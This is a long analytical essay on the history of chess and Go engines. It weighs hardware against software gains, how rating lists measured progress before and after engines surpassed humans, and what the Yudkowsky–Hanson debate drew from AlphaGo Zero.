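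Hippke thought the estimates of computing power were probably accurate to within 20% and certainly to within 50%. At 52 points per doubling, even a 50% error would change the rating by only about 30 points. The engine also had more memory than a 486 would, though Hippke later found that memory makes little difference to Stockfish. The neural engine Leela needed a 200 MHz Pentium to reach a rating of about 3000, which is twice the computing power that Stockfish 8 needed.

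In 2025 a tester writing as EvilNalu tried to find out how slow a computer must be before a current engine plays only as well as the best humans. *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* describes running Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer with roughly the processor of a cheap phone from 2010. Stockfish examined 2,200 positions a second and easily beat the Fritz program that had drawn with Kramnik in 2002, which examined 3.5 million a second.

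EvilNalu then slowed the little computer further and gave it a thirtieth of its opponent's time. The opponent was now Stockfish 1.0, which had done slightly better than the old Fritz in a 100-game match and stood in for a human rated 2850.

| Stockfish 17.1's effective speed | Wins, draws and losses | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 positions a second | 22, 28, 50 | 2750 |
| About 100 positions a second (double the time) | 43, 33, 24 | 2900 |

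With 100 games, the 95% range for the second rating is about 2860 to 2975. The 2850 for Stockfish 1.0 is a guess based on Fritz's eight games against Kramnik. But an error of even 200 points would hardly matter, because Deep Blue examined two million times as many positions.

Stockfish 17.1 spends longer on each position, so counting positions exaggerates the reduction in computing power. EvilNalu found that it examines about 35% as many positions a second as Stockfish 6 on the same computer, so 100 positions take it as long as nearly 300 take the older engine. Stockfish 8 examined about 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, a processor in the same class as the fast 486. Very roughly, Stockfish may have cut the computing power needed for world-champion play by another factor of ten between 2016 and 2025. However, a real computer as slow as the one EvilNalu simulated could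 not run Stockfish 17.1, because the engine's neural network would not fit in the computer's memory.

### An old engine on a new computer

The other half of Christiano's experiment was harder. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke wanted to use Fritz from 1997, but it could not communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, another leading program of the 1990s, which could do so through an adapter. It lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish.

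On a 90 MHz Pentium, Rebel had been rated 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. The Elo formula predicts that an engine so far behind will score about 1.5 points in 1,000 games. If the modern computer had made Rebel 300 points stronger, the engine should have scored about eight. Either faster hardware did little for Rebel or the adapter slowed it down, and the result can't show which.

Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, good home processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13. Eight times as much closed 189 rating points of the gap between them.

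The gap was 379 points on CCRL's rating list but 631 in tests that Stockfish's developers ran between versions. The faster computer therefore closed 50% of the gap by the first measure and 30% by the second. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of progress in chess and software the rest.

This probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps come from games on equal computers, so they include only software progress. Somebody who replaced both the 2013 engine and the 2013 computer would have gained the whole software gap plus about 189 points from the new computer. Hardware's share would then be 189 of 568 points (33%) on the rating list's scale and 189 of 820 (23%) on the developers' scale.

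Hardware's share can also be calculated without ratings. The new computer was equivalent to an eightfold increase in computing power (three doublings), and the new engine to a 32-fold increase (five doublings). By that count, hardware contributed three of the eight doublings, or 38%. Hippke expected longer games to give similar results but did not test them.

### Why an engine gains more against itself

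The developers' tests made Stockfish's progress look 66% larger than the rating list did. Part of the difference may come from the openings and time limits, but testing an engine against its own earlier versions is also likely to show larger gains. As with KataGo's networks, a new version may gain by exploiting weaknesses in the old one that unrelated engines don't share. Developers also keep changes because they beat the previous version, so they select for whatever works against that opponent.

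Making an engine faster without changing its program seems to cause less of this inflation. In the forum discussion *Elo versus speed*, a tester ran the engines Stockfish, Crafty and Texel at three speeds, each double the last, and matched all nine combinations against one another. In the published results, doubling an engine's speed gained an average of 163 points against copies of itself and 140 against the other two engines. The first gain is about 16% larger, a much smaller gap than in the comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13.

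### Why 1995 gives a different answer

Christiano later used Hippke's measurements to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which had won the 1995 world computer championship. With better software, someone could have won that event using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. These gains amount to between five and six doublings for software and at least ten for hardware, so hardware contributed nearly two thirds of the doublings, or more.

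Between 2013 and 2021, by contrast, software contributed more. One reason is that processors were improving more slowly, with an eightfold gain in eight years (a doubling every 32 months) compared with a thousandfold gain over two decades (a doubling every two years). The comparison with Fritz also uses a lower standard of play, the level needed to win in 1995. Christiano noted that software looks far more important if the target is the level of 2015, because old programs can't use enough computing power to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a similar problem in language models, where most of the measured software progress came from two innovations that help more at larger scales.

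Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because it has no neural network, so training on large computers could not distort the comparison. But its developers had relied on Fishtest's donated computers, which a programmer in 1995 could not have matched, so some of the improvement attributed to software still came from hardware.

### What a doubling of search is worth

All these estimates depend on how much an engine gains from searching more, and that gain varies. A tester played the 2013 engine Houdini 3 against itself, giving one side twice as many nodes per move. The table shows about half of the results.

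| Nodes per move | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 | 237 |
| 64,000 | 179 |
| 256,000 | 136 |
| 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 4,096,000 | 79 |

The side with more nodes would score about 85% at the top of the table and 61% at the bottom. Thompson, testing Belle, and Heinz, testing Fritz, had found the same decline with each extra ply. Hippke found that Stockfish 8 levelled off sooner than Houdini, with its gain dropping below 70 Elo points at around a million nodes per move, while Houdini was still gaining 79 at four million.

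People quote different figures for the Elo gained by doubling an engine's speed because the gain falls as the time limit rises. The old rule of 50 to 70 points probably comes from a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn, according to *Elo versus speed*, which mostly found gains of 100 to 200 points in fast games. In measurements by Stockfish's developers, reprinted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), making the engine 16% faster added 32 points when each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, but only 21 when each had six times as long. It takes 4.7 such steps to double the speed, so a doubling would add about 150 points at the shorter limit and 97 at the longer one.

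Researchers also use such figures to turn rating points into computing power. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research progress, does this for Stockfish with the formula

improvement factor = e^(rating gain / 143)

which makes a doubling worth 99 points. The survey concludes that Stockfish's software became 55% more efficient each year. Hippke's experiment offers a check on the conversion. For the gap between Stockfish 3 and 13, the formula gives a factor of 82 if the gap is 631 points and 14 if it is 379, while the actual matches gave 32. An estimate of software progress from ratings can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, in either direction.

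Engines with neural networks also gain less from each further doubling of search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network by AlphaZero's method on eight GPUs for two and a half days, then rated it against Stockfish 13 rather than against itself. Its rating was 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The gain per doubling fell from about 141 points to 57 and then 41. For the two largest searches, the program explored several lines at once to save time, which may have weakened its play.

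Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that top chess engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, compared with about 70 Elo points in the past. Another contributor questioned whether engines fail to find better moves when given twice the time. Engines could find better moves and still gain almost no Elo, because better moves seldom change the result when most games are draws.

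### Why a regression gives hardware 88%

Neil Thompson and colleagues compared many programs over several decades and reached a very different figure from Hippke's. They fit a straight line relating ratings to the logarithm of computing power.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
| Average rating gain per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |
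| Rating gain per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Variation that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |

In chess, Thompson and colleagues measure computing power by how many positions a program examines each second. In Go, they use arithmetic operations per second and include only programs since 1990, because earlier data were scarce. The similar gains of 242 and 246 points are probably a coincidence, since chess and Go points are on different scales.

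Hardware and software improved over the same years, so a regression of ratings on computing power alone can't separate their effects. Suppose that ratings rise by 40 points a year, 20 from faster computers and 20 from better programs, and that computers become ten times as fast every seven years. Ratings then rise by exactly 280 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. In the regression, computing power explains 100% of the variation in ratings, although a computer ten times as fast would add only 140 points to any given program.

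Adding a separate term for the passage of time doesn't help much if the two rise together. *Estimating Idea Production* gives a rule of thumb for how much information is left:

effective number of observations = n × (1 − ρ²)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between the two causes. In Thompson's chess data, the year accounts for 88% of the variation in computing power (ρ² = 0.88). For separating the effect of faster computers from that of steadily improving software, the 31 chess programs therefore provide only about as much information as four would if computing power and year were uncorrelated.

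The percentages in the last row of the table measure how closely programs follow the line, not hardware's share of progress. In Go, computing power grew 95% a year, which is 0.29 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 246 points per tenfold increase, that growth would add 71 points a year, or 85% of the average annual gain. Computing power explains only 49% of the variation because Go programs were more scattered around their line, typically about 400 points from it, compared with 180 in chess.

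Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power caused the improvement, because engineers have shown experimentally that it improves results and have paid heavily for it. This is good evidence that hardware helped. Their estimate of how much chess engines gained from added computing power is also plausible, because it is close to what the Swedish testers measured when they sped up a single program. Hardware may well have contributed most of the improvement in the decades up to Deep Blue.

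The regression line fits later engines less well. In 2006, Deep Fritz searched at one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. According to the regression, it should have been almost 340 points weaker, yet it beat the world champion more clearly than Deep Blue had. Between Fruit in 2005 and the Stockfish of 2016, software alone added about 50 points a year on the CCRL rating list, more than the average annual gain from all causes in Thompson's data. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument based on spending is weaker for chess after 1997, when people began using cheaper computers.

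The 88% therefore measures how closely strength and speed rose together over six decades, while Hippke's 30 to 50% comes from changing the speed of one engine and covers only 2013 to 2021. Hippke's experiment is the better guide to what hardware caused in those years.

### Trading training for search

Engines that use neural networks need computing power for training as well as for play. A commenter on Christiano's proposal gave the example of the Go engine KataGo, which holds a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server while running on a single processor core and looking at one position per move. In a test on old hardware, all of that strength would count as a gain from software, although the network could hardly have been trained without modern GPUs.

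Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. Jones used Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because the board can be made smaller without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 versions at various stages of training. For each board size, every pair of versions played 1,024 games.

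Up to the level of perfect play, every tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points. An engine with twice as much training as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the games. That matches a simple model in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, because a player who draws twice as many numbers has the highest one two thirds of the time. Jones speculates that more training similarly gives an engine a larger pool of strategies, but says the match may be a coincidence.

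On the 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training could reduce the search needed for the same strength of play by a factor of about 15. An engine that needed 300 nodes per move could then play equally well with 20. Training happens only once, so this reduces total computation if the engine plays enough games. More training can't reduce the search any further once the engine uses only one node per move.

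Hex has no draws, and Jones's networks could reach perfect play on these small boards, so the exact figures may not apply to chess or full-sized Go. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago. Stockfish's developers make a similar exchange by training on Leela's evaluations, so users benefit from Leela's self-play without repeating that computation whenever they analyse a game.

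### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without search. They collected 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single processor more than 24 years. A transformer with 270 million adjustable weights learned to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, it predicts the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest value.

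The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The two groups of opponents rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs play on in lost positions where people would resign, which gives the network more chances to go wrong. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

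Ruoss and colleagues call the network's online rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run well above tournament ratings and nobody has tested such networks at slow time limits. The network also had help from Stockfish, which checked the position and chose among the network's five best moves when all five seemed almost certain to win. Without this help, the network could switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

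Ruoss and colleagues compared their network with AlphaZero and Leela, with and without search, in a tournament among programs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) later tested a newer Leela network in a separate tournament, setting the scale so that Ruoss's network kept its rating of 2299.

| Network | Plays its most probable move | Evaluates each legal move | Searches 400 times |
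|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, older network | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | – |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2374 | 2466 | – |

Even this short search added 693 points to AlphaZero's first choice and 566 to Leela's. But the older Leela network, evaluating each legal move once, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search. Better training and a better network had made up for nearly all the strength AlphaZero gained from its 400 searches, though Leela was still weaker without search than with it.

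The Chessformer network also shows how much a network's design matters. When it plays its most probable move, it uses less than a fiftieth of the computation per move that Ruoss's network does, yet it is about 75 points stronger. Without search, it outperformed a convolutional Leela network of similar size by 278 points, but Monroe and colleagues report a gain of just over 100 points in the full engine, which uses search. Search can correct many of the weaker network's mistakes, so a better network makes less difference.

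Larger searches widen the gap again. Braun's small network was rated only 1,658 when it played its most probable move. The first 100 searches added 798 points, and going from 100 to 100,000 added another 795. In Go, search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. No network is yet strong enough for an engine to compete with the best without search.

Leela's networks learn to imitate the results of a search, which may not be the best preparation for playing without one. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the Chessformer network further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. When they trained it on puzzles alone, it solved even more puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points.

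A network playing without search may still look ahead. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that a Leela network represents good future moves internally while choosing the current one. On some puzzles, networks of this kind find the winning move in their middle layers but switch to a safer move in the final layers. The network may therefore now do some of what search used to do during a game, having learned it from searches during training.

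## Was progress slower or faster after the crossing?

### The Swedish list

SSDF's volunteers rated chess engines from 1984 until the end of 2023, so their list covers the years before and after the crossing. The top engine's rating was 1631 at the end of 1984, 2418 in 1997, 2902 in 2006, 3238 in 2008, 3334 in 2015, 3573 in 2020 and 3586 in 2023. If the crossing came in 1997, with Deep Blue's victory, the top rating rose by 61 points a year before it and 50 a year from then to 2020. If it came in 2006, the top rating rose by 58 points a year before it and 48 a year from then to 2020. With either date, progress slowed by about a sixth.

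Other dates give quite different results.

| Period | Leader's gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1997 | 787 | 61 |
| 1985–1997 | 591 | 49 |
| 1984–2006 | 1,271 | 58 |
| 1997–2008 | 820 | 75 |
| 1997–2020 | 1,155 | 50 |
| 1997–2023 | 1,168 | 45 |
| 2006–2020 | 671 | 48 |
| 2006–2023 | 684 | 40 |
| 2008–2020 | 335 | 28 |

In the eleven years after Deep Blue's win, the leader's rating rose faster than it had before. In the next twelve it rose less than half as fast as before 1997. The starting year matters too. In 1985 a new chess computer, the Mephisto Amsterdam, took the lead with a rating 196 points above the previous year's leader. Without that one year, the rate before 1997 falls to 49 points, and the slowdown to 2020 disappears. The series in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) happens to begin in 1985. (Its ratings up to 2019 come from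 a Chess.com video, which somebody went through by hand.)

SSDF lowered its ratings by 100 points in 2000, which is another possible source of error. The leader's rating in the series rose by 13 points that year, so whoever compiled the series had probably lowered the earlier ratings as well. If not, the series understates progress after 1997 by about four points a year. Correcting for that would close less than half of the gap with the 61 points a year before then.

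*performance trends in ai* (2017) points out that linear growth in Elo ratings corresponds to exponential growth in the ratio of expected scores. That ratio doubles with every 120 points. At 61 points a year, the leading engine's odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every two years, and at 50 points a year, about every two years and five months. So the slowdown on the Swedish list was a drop in the exponential growth rate, like an economy growing by 2% a year instead of 2.4%.

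### The jump in 2008

In 2008 the top rating rose 303 points, from 2935 to 3238, which was just over a quarter of the total gain between 1997 and 2023. AI Impacts checked the ratings up to 2018 for sudden jumps, measuring each by how many years of ordinary progress it was worth. It found none of ten years or more. The 2008 jump was the most notable, at about four years. The top rating had risen 57 points a year up to 2007, so the 2008 gain was 246 points more than expected, or 4.3 years' worth. A ten-year jump would have needed a gain of more than 600 points in one year.

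In 2008, the Swedish rating list SSDF replaced its test computer, a 1.2 GHz Athlon, with a 2.4 GHz quad-core Intel Q6600, and Rybka 3 came out around the same time. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to separate the two effects. The average engine on SSDF gained 120 points around then, and the jump on SSDF was bigger by roughly the same amount than on CCRL and CEGT, whose testers had not changed computers. Faster hardware therefore accounts for something like 120 points of SSDF's 303-point jump, and Rybka for most of the rest. Across six fields, including chess and Go, Grace found that software usually improved in small steps that add up to a fairly smooth curve over several years.

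After 2008, the top rating on the Swedish list slipped from 3238 to 3221 by the end of 2012, with some version of Rybka leading throughout. Other engines improved in those years, but Houdini, which overtook Rybka, never appears among the Swedish year-end leaders, and Stockfish first appears in 2015. This is probably because the volunteers had not tested the newest engines, or had not tested them enough. When they caught up, the gain looked small. The Swedish leader of 2014, Komodo 7, was only 57 points above Rybka 3's 2008 rating, while another comparison put Stockfish 5 about 240 points above the Rybka of 2008. The figure of 28 points a year for 2008 to 2020 is therefore partly a result of an unusually high starting point and the later failure to test the right engines.

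New leaders' initial ratings also tend to be too high. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) announced the first engine above 3600, a version of Leela rated 3610 after 297 games. By December it had played 600 games and its rating had fallen to 3586.

### Progress on an unchanged computer

SSDF kept each of its later test computers for years, and in those years the leaders could improve only through better software.

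| Test computer | Period | Leader's rating | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2001–2007 | 2709 to 2935 | 38 |
| Intel Q6600, four cores | 2008–2016 | 3238 to 3366 | 16 |
| Ryzen 1800X, eight cores | 2017–2021 | 3406 to 3578 | 43 |

The total is 526 points in 18 years, or 29 a year. The middle figure is probably too low, for the reasons above. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) rates Rybka 4 (2010) and Stockfish 9 (2018) both on the Q6600. The gap is 245 points, or about 31 a year.

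Before 1997 the volunteers changed computers almost every year, so software's contribution has to be estimated. The leader of 1984 ran at 4 MHz and the leader of 1997 at 200 MHz, a difference of 5.6 doublings. At SSDF's figure of 70 points per doubling, the faster clock speed accounts for about 395 points. That leaves 392 points for software, or 30 a year. But a Pentium also did far more in each clock cycle than the 8-bit processor of 1984, so hardware must have contributed more than 395 points, and software less than 30 a year.

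On this evidence, software improved at least as fast after the crossing as before it, but faster computers contributed less. The same program, Mephisto Portorose, led in both 1989 and 1990, and it gained 111 points when it moved to a processor with three times the clock speed. In 2017 SSDF moved from four cores at 2.4 GHz to eight at 3.6 GHz, also a threefold increase if cores are multiplied by clock speed. Five engines in the 2022 list have ratings on both computers, and they averaged 59 points higher on the newer one, about half of Portorose's gain. Stockfish 9 was 37 points higher, and the other four were between 26 and 103 points higher. The comparison is crude, because engines can't use extra cores as efficiently as a faster clock, and a rating based on a few hundred games can be off by 40 points.

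The upgrades also stopped. SSDF was still using its 2017 computer for its last list, at the end of December 2023. In January 2024 a commenter on Sandin's *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (2023) pointed out that a current twelve-core processor was about four times as fast. At the rate of the previous upgrade, that would have added perhaps 75 points, raising the average for 1997 to 2023 from 45 points a year to 48. Tests on an eight-core computer also miss the benefit of some features in the newest software. For example, Stockfish 17 runs up to 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor on machines with several processors and more than 100 cores.

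### The strongest machine of any kind

The Swedish list has a more basic problem as a record of the strongest machines, because it never included Deep Blue. The list's leader in 1997, HIARCS 6, was rated 2418 on an ordinary Pentium. Regan estimated from Deep Blue's moves that it played at about 2850. Home engines therefore spent the next eight or nine years catching up with Deep Blue, but their gains appear on the list as progress beyond the crossing.

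We could also compare the strongest machines of any kind, starting with Bernstein's 1957 program, which Moravec rated at 800. Ratings rose 2,050 points in the 40 years from that program to Deep Blue, or 51 a year. They rose another 723 points in the 23 years from Deep Blue to the leader of the Swedish list in 2020, or 31 a year. Progress therefore slowed by almost 40%, compared with 17% on the Swedish list alone. If we start instead with Belle, which had a master's rating of about 2200 in 1983, the rate before the crossing was 46 points a year and the slowdown was about 32%.

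These rates mix several scales, and Regan's estimate has a margin of error of 190 points either way. If Deep Blue's true rating was 2660, the rates become 47 before and 40 after, a slowdown about as large as the one on the Swedish list. If it was 3040, they become 56 and 23. Ratings among engines may also be stretched compared with human ratings, in which case the later progress was even smaller.

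Most of the slowdown came right after 1997. Sonas's estimates for Deep Blue in 1997 and Hydra in 2005 are only about 44 points apart, although the leader of the Swedish list gained 390 points in those eight years. Each estimate is based on only six games, so the difference means little, but there is no evidence that any machine in 2004 was far stronger than Deep Blue. IBM had dismantled the project, and home computers and cheaper special-purpose hardware took that long to catch up.

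### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go engines improved in a very different pattern from chess engines. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs have gained an average of 84 points a year since 1990. Successive versions of AlphaGo gained about 2,040 points in two years, twelve times that rate.

| Step | Gain | Time | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 595 | 5 months | about 1,400 |
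| AlphaGo Lee to Master (January 2017) | about 1,060 | 10 months | about 1,300 |
| Master to AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | about 385 | 9 months | about 500 |

If the crossing came with the win over Lee Sedol, two of the three steps came after it, and progress just after the crossing was more than ten times as fast as in the decades before. If the crossing came in 2017, only the last step, which was the slowest, came after it. All three steps were much faster than the long-run average. They were measured from games among DeepMind's own programs, which tend to exaggerate gains but are very unlikely to do so by a factor of six or more.

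The burst began before AlphaGo was superhuman. In DeepMind's 2016 tests, Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, was rated 1929, and the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines was rated 3140. At the ordinary rate of 84 points a year, that 1,211-point gap would have taken more than 14 years to close, so Go had the kind of jump that AI Impacts looked for in chess and didn't find. But with a single GPU, AlphaGo was rated 2181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone, or three years of ordinary progress. The other 959 points came from more hardware.

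The jump also followed several years in which the best programs had hardly improved. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend at the time and predicted that programs would overtake people in about four years, which was off by one year. An extrapolation made in 2015 would have given a later date because of the slowdown, but AlphaGo then returned programs to roughly the old trend.

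Nobody has a continuous rating series for Go engines after 2017. DeepMind's next Go engine, AlphaZero, scored 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, a lead of 78 Elo points, but DeepMind did not report a match with the stronger 40-day version. KataGo gained more than 700 Elo points between its first two long runs, but this was measured only against its own networks, and it started from a level that other engines had already reached. Handicap stones are the only measure that covers the whole period. In 2008 MoGo needed nine stones to beat a professional, and less than eight years later AlphaGo needed none against Lee Sedol, a gain of over one stone a year. By 2026 the best engines could give most professionals two stones, though not Shin Jin-seo under favourable conditions, which is a gain of about a fifth of a stone a year since AlphaGo's win.

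Progress in Go became at least five times slower after the crossing when measured by handicap, but it was faster for at least a year and a half when measured by Elo. Both can be true because, near perfect play, a gain of hundreds of Elo points may be worth only a fraction of a handicap stone.

### Counting years instead of points

AI Impacts counts about 49 years from beginner to superhuman level in chess and more than 30 in Go, and these counts don't depend on any rating scale. For the time after the crossing, AI Impacts gives both 11 and 14 years for chess in the same article, and Grace gives three years for Go. These post-crossing figures only measure the time from the crossing to 2020. Six more years have passed since then, and the engines are still improving.

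The length of the human range depends on where one thinks it begins. Most people have never studied Go, and an adult who trained seriously might reach a few dan as an amateur. If the range begins at the level a typical person would reach after long practice, programs entered it around 2011, when Zen reached 4 dan, and left it in 2016 or 2017, so they took five or six years to cross it instead of thirty. The distance from an untalented but well-trained player to the world champion may be only about ten stones. If doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's adds one stone, which is a guess, a network about a thousand times as large would cover that distance.

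Over the longest available period, with the human range starting at beginner level, chess engines improved about equally fast before and after the crossing. Their ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, a gain of 43 points a year. They then gained 48 points a year from 2006 to 2020, or 40 a year if the period is extended to 2023.

### Search, draws and slower computers

Chess progress slowed partly because each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points to an engine that already looks far ahead. The threefold upgrades of 1990 and 2017 are consistent with this. *Performance Trends in AI* notes that AlphaGo also had diminishing returns, with exponential growth in hardware producing at most linear growth in its rating. Going from one GPU to eight added 709 points, or 236 per doubling, while going from eight to 176 added 250, or 56 per doubling.

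But the decline in rating points gained per doubling of computer speed is unrelated to the human level. Ken Thompson saw it in Belle at ratings around 2000, and Heinz found the same in Fritz. If an engine's programmers had only run it on faster computers, its rating would have risen more and more slowly through the whole human range. Processors also improved more slowly after about 2005, so doublings became less frequent while each one added fewer points. Together, these two causes are consistent with the fixed-computer figures, in which software's contribution stays steady and hardware's shrinks.

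Draws account for much of the slowdown in rating gains after 2018. The top rating on the Swedish list rose 13 points in the three years after 2020, and the first eight engines on the final list are within 18 points of one another. Sandin lists a match on that computer between Stockfish 16 and Stockfish 8, which came out more than six years apart. The newer version won 28–12, which corresponds to a lead of only 147 points. The top ratings on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess have also levelled off. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) put the engine Torch first with 4090 points, and *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) put Stockfish 18 first with 4103. By September the leader, Reckless, had 4101.

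Tests from unbalanced openings still show gains of about 30 points a year, so the flat rating lists understate how much engines have improved since 2020. Pohl, who runs such tests, calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engine ratings no longer have a realistic human equivalent. Draws can't explain the slow progress in the years after 1997, when Deep Blue's successors were losing games to grandmasters, or any change of pace in Go.

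### Money and new methods

The two largest changes of pace coincided with changes in spending. In chess, IBM stopped funding Deep Blue once it had reached its goal, and the strongest machine then improved very little until home computers caught up. In Go, large spending began just before the crossing. Academics, hobbyists and small companies had written most of the earlier programs. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and calls it the largest AI experiment of its time. It also estimates that the cost of the largest experiments was then growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a rate nobody could sustain for long.

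The spending produced such a burst because networks that predict good moves had just become possible. A company that had spent $10 million on more computers for Crazy Stone in 2013 would have run into diminishing returns from search. Spending on that scale also soon became unnecessary, since KataGo surpassed one of AlphaGo Zero's successors with a fiftieth of that engine's computing power.

The timing of new methods was a matter of luck. In Go, deep networks arrived about two years before the crossing and took engines through the human range and beyond it without a pause. The comparable change in chess was NNUE, which Stockfish adopted in 2020, at least 14 years after the crossing. Null-move pruning and late-move reductions spread in the years around the chess crossing. If deep networks had come ten years later, Go engines would probably have passed the best professionals gradually, as chess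 engines did, and a burst of improvement would have come later, well above the human level.

### The loss of the teacher

Once an engine is stronger than every person, people can't show it better moves. If engines had depended on such help, they should have slowed down just above the best human players. This happened with one kind of program, a DeepMind network trained on human games, which levelled off at a rating of about 3,500, some 600 points above a professional.

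AlphaGo Zero also slowed down near the level of the best humans, but it never learned from human games, so losing a human teacher can't explain its slowdown. Master started from human games and still went on to reach a rating of 4,800. In chess, human advice contributed little to an engine's strength even in Deep Blue's time, and software on unchanged computers gained about as much each year after the grandmasters left as it could have gained before.

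The loss of human teachers is the explanation with the least support in both chess and Go. That may be only because test games and search could replace them. Losing human teachers could matter a great deal in fields where no such replacement exists.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Some AI researchers have used the record of the two games as evidence of how fast AI in general will pass the human level. The best-known argument came after AlphaGo Zero was announced in October 2017, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to a long-running disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky thought an AI system could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which the two called "foom". Hanson expected AI to depend on a large stock of specialised knowledge and components, built up by many companies, which would keep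 any one system from getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported the first view in three ways. It did without centuries of human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. A single laboratory built it, using a simpler design than its predecessor's and without a market of suppliers. And in two years Go programs went from losing to every professional to being far better than all of them, although no program was improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he had bet against such fast progress and lost.

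Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had several that were superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and none had come close to running an economy. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so finding another good one is little evidence of whether the final one will let its inventors overtake everyone else. He thought at the time that human-level AI might be centuries away if progress continued at its past rate.

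The later history of Go supports neither side completely. DeepMind's lead was short, since within about fifteen months of the announcement a Korean games publisher had an engine that beat the national champion. KataGo soon made that strength available to anyone with a good graphics card. This is closer to Hanson's expectation that knowledge spreads. But the tools that spread were simple and general, as Yudkowsky had said, and needed hardly any help from Go experts. Outside games, large language models have made Hanson's timeline of centuries look much too long. They also fit Yudkowsky's view better, because one kind of network does a very wide range of work. But they learned mostly from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without.

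Paul Christiano, who proposed the matches between old and new chess engines, instead attributes the jump in Go to a sudden increase in effort. Few people had a financial reason to build a strong Go program, so the field was small until DeepMind put a large team and a lot of hardware into it. Progress should be smoother in a field that already attracts as much money as investors will risk, because nobody can increase the effort there so sharply. The single-GPU version of AlphaGo supports this explanation, because it was only modestly better than the commercial programs of its time. Chess also supports it, because several companies were competing for customers in the 1990s and no jump amounted to more than about four years of progress.

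The jump in strength was also less surprising by the time AlphaGo faced the best players. People had already seen its result against Fan Hui, and the day before the match with Lee Sedol, two public forecasting sites put its chance of winning at about 65%.

Yudkowsky's broader argument centers on AI that speeds up its own development by doing AI research, which chess and Go engines can't do. A better chess engine doesn't design faster processors or invent new search methods. Programmers did that work at a human pace both before and after engines surpassed human champions, so the rating lists don't measure the effect of AI doing it. Yudkowsky answered that progress in games had been fast even without this effect, and that adding it could only make progress faster.

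### Exact rules and cheap games

The standard objection to such comparisons is that board games are unusually easy to learn from. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Each simulated game uses almost no resources, and the result is always clear.

Stockfish's testing illustrates how much quick trials matter. Its developers need about 51,000 games to judge a change worth two Elo points. At an average of 48 seconds per game, that takes a single processor about four weeks, but Fishtest's volunteers can do it in hours. The same test would take 140 years in a laboratory that ran one day-long experiment at a time. Researchers in such a field would have to look for larger improvements or reason about which ones should work, and a more knowledgeable teacher helps most with those tasks.

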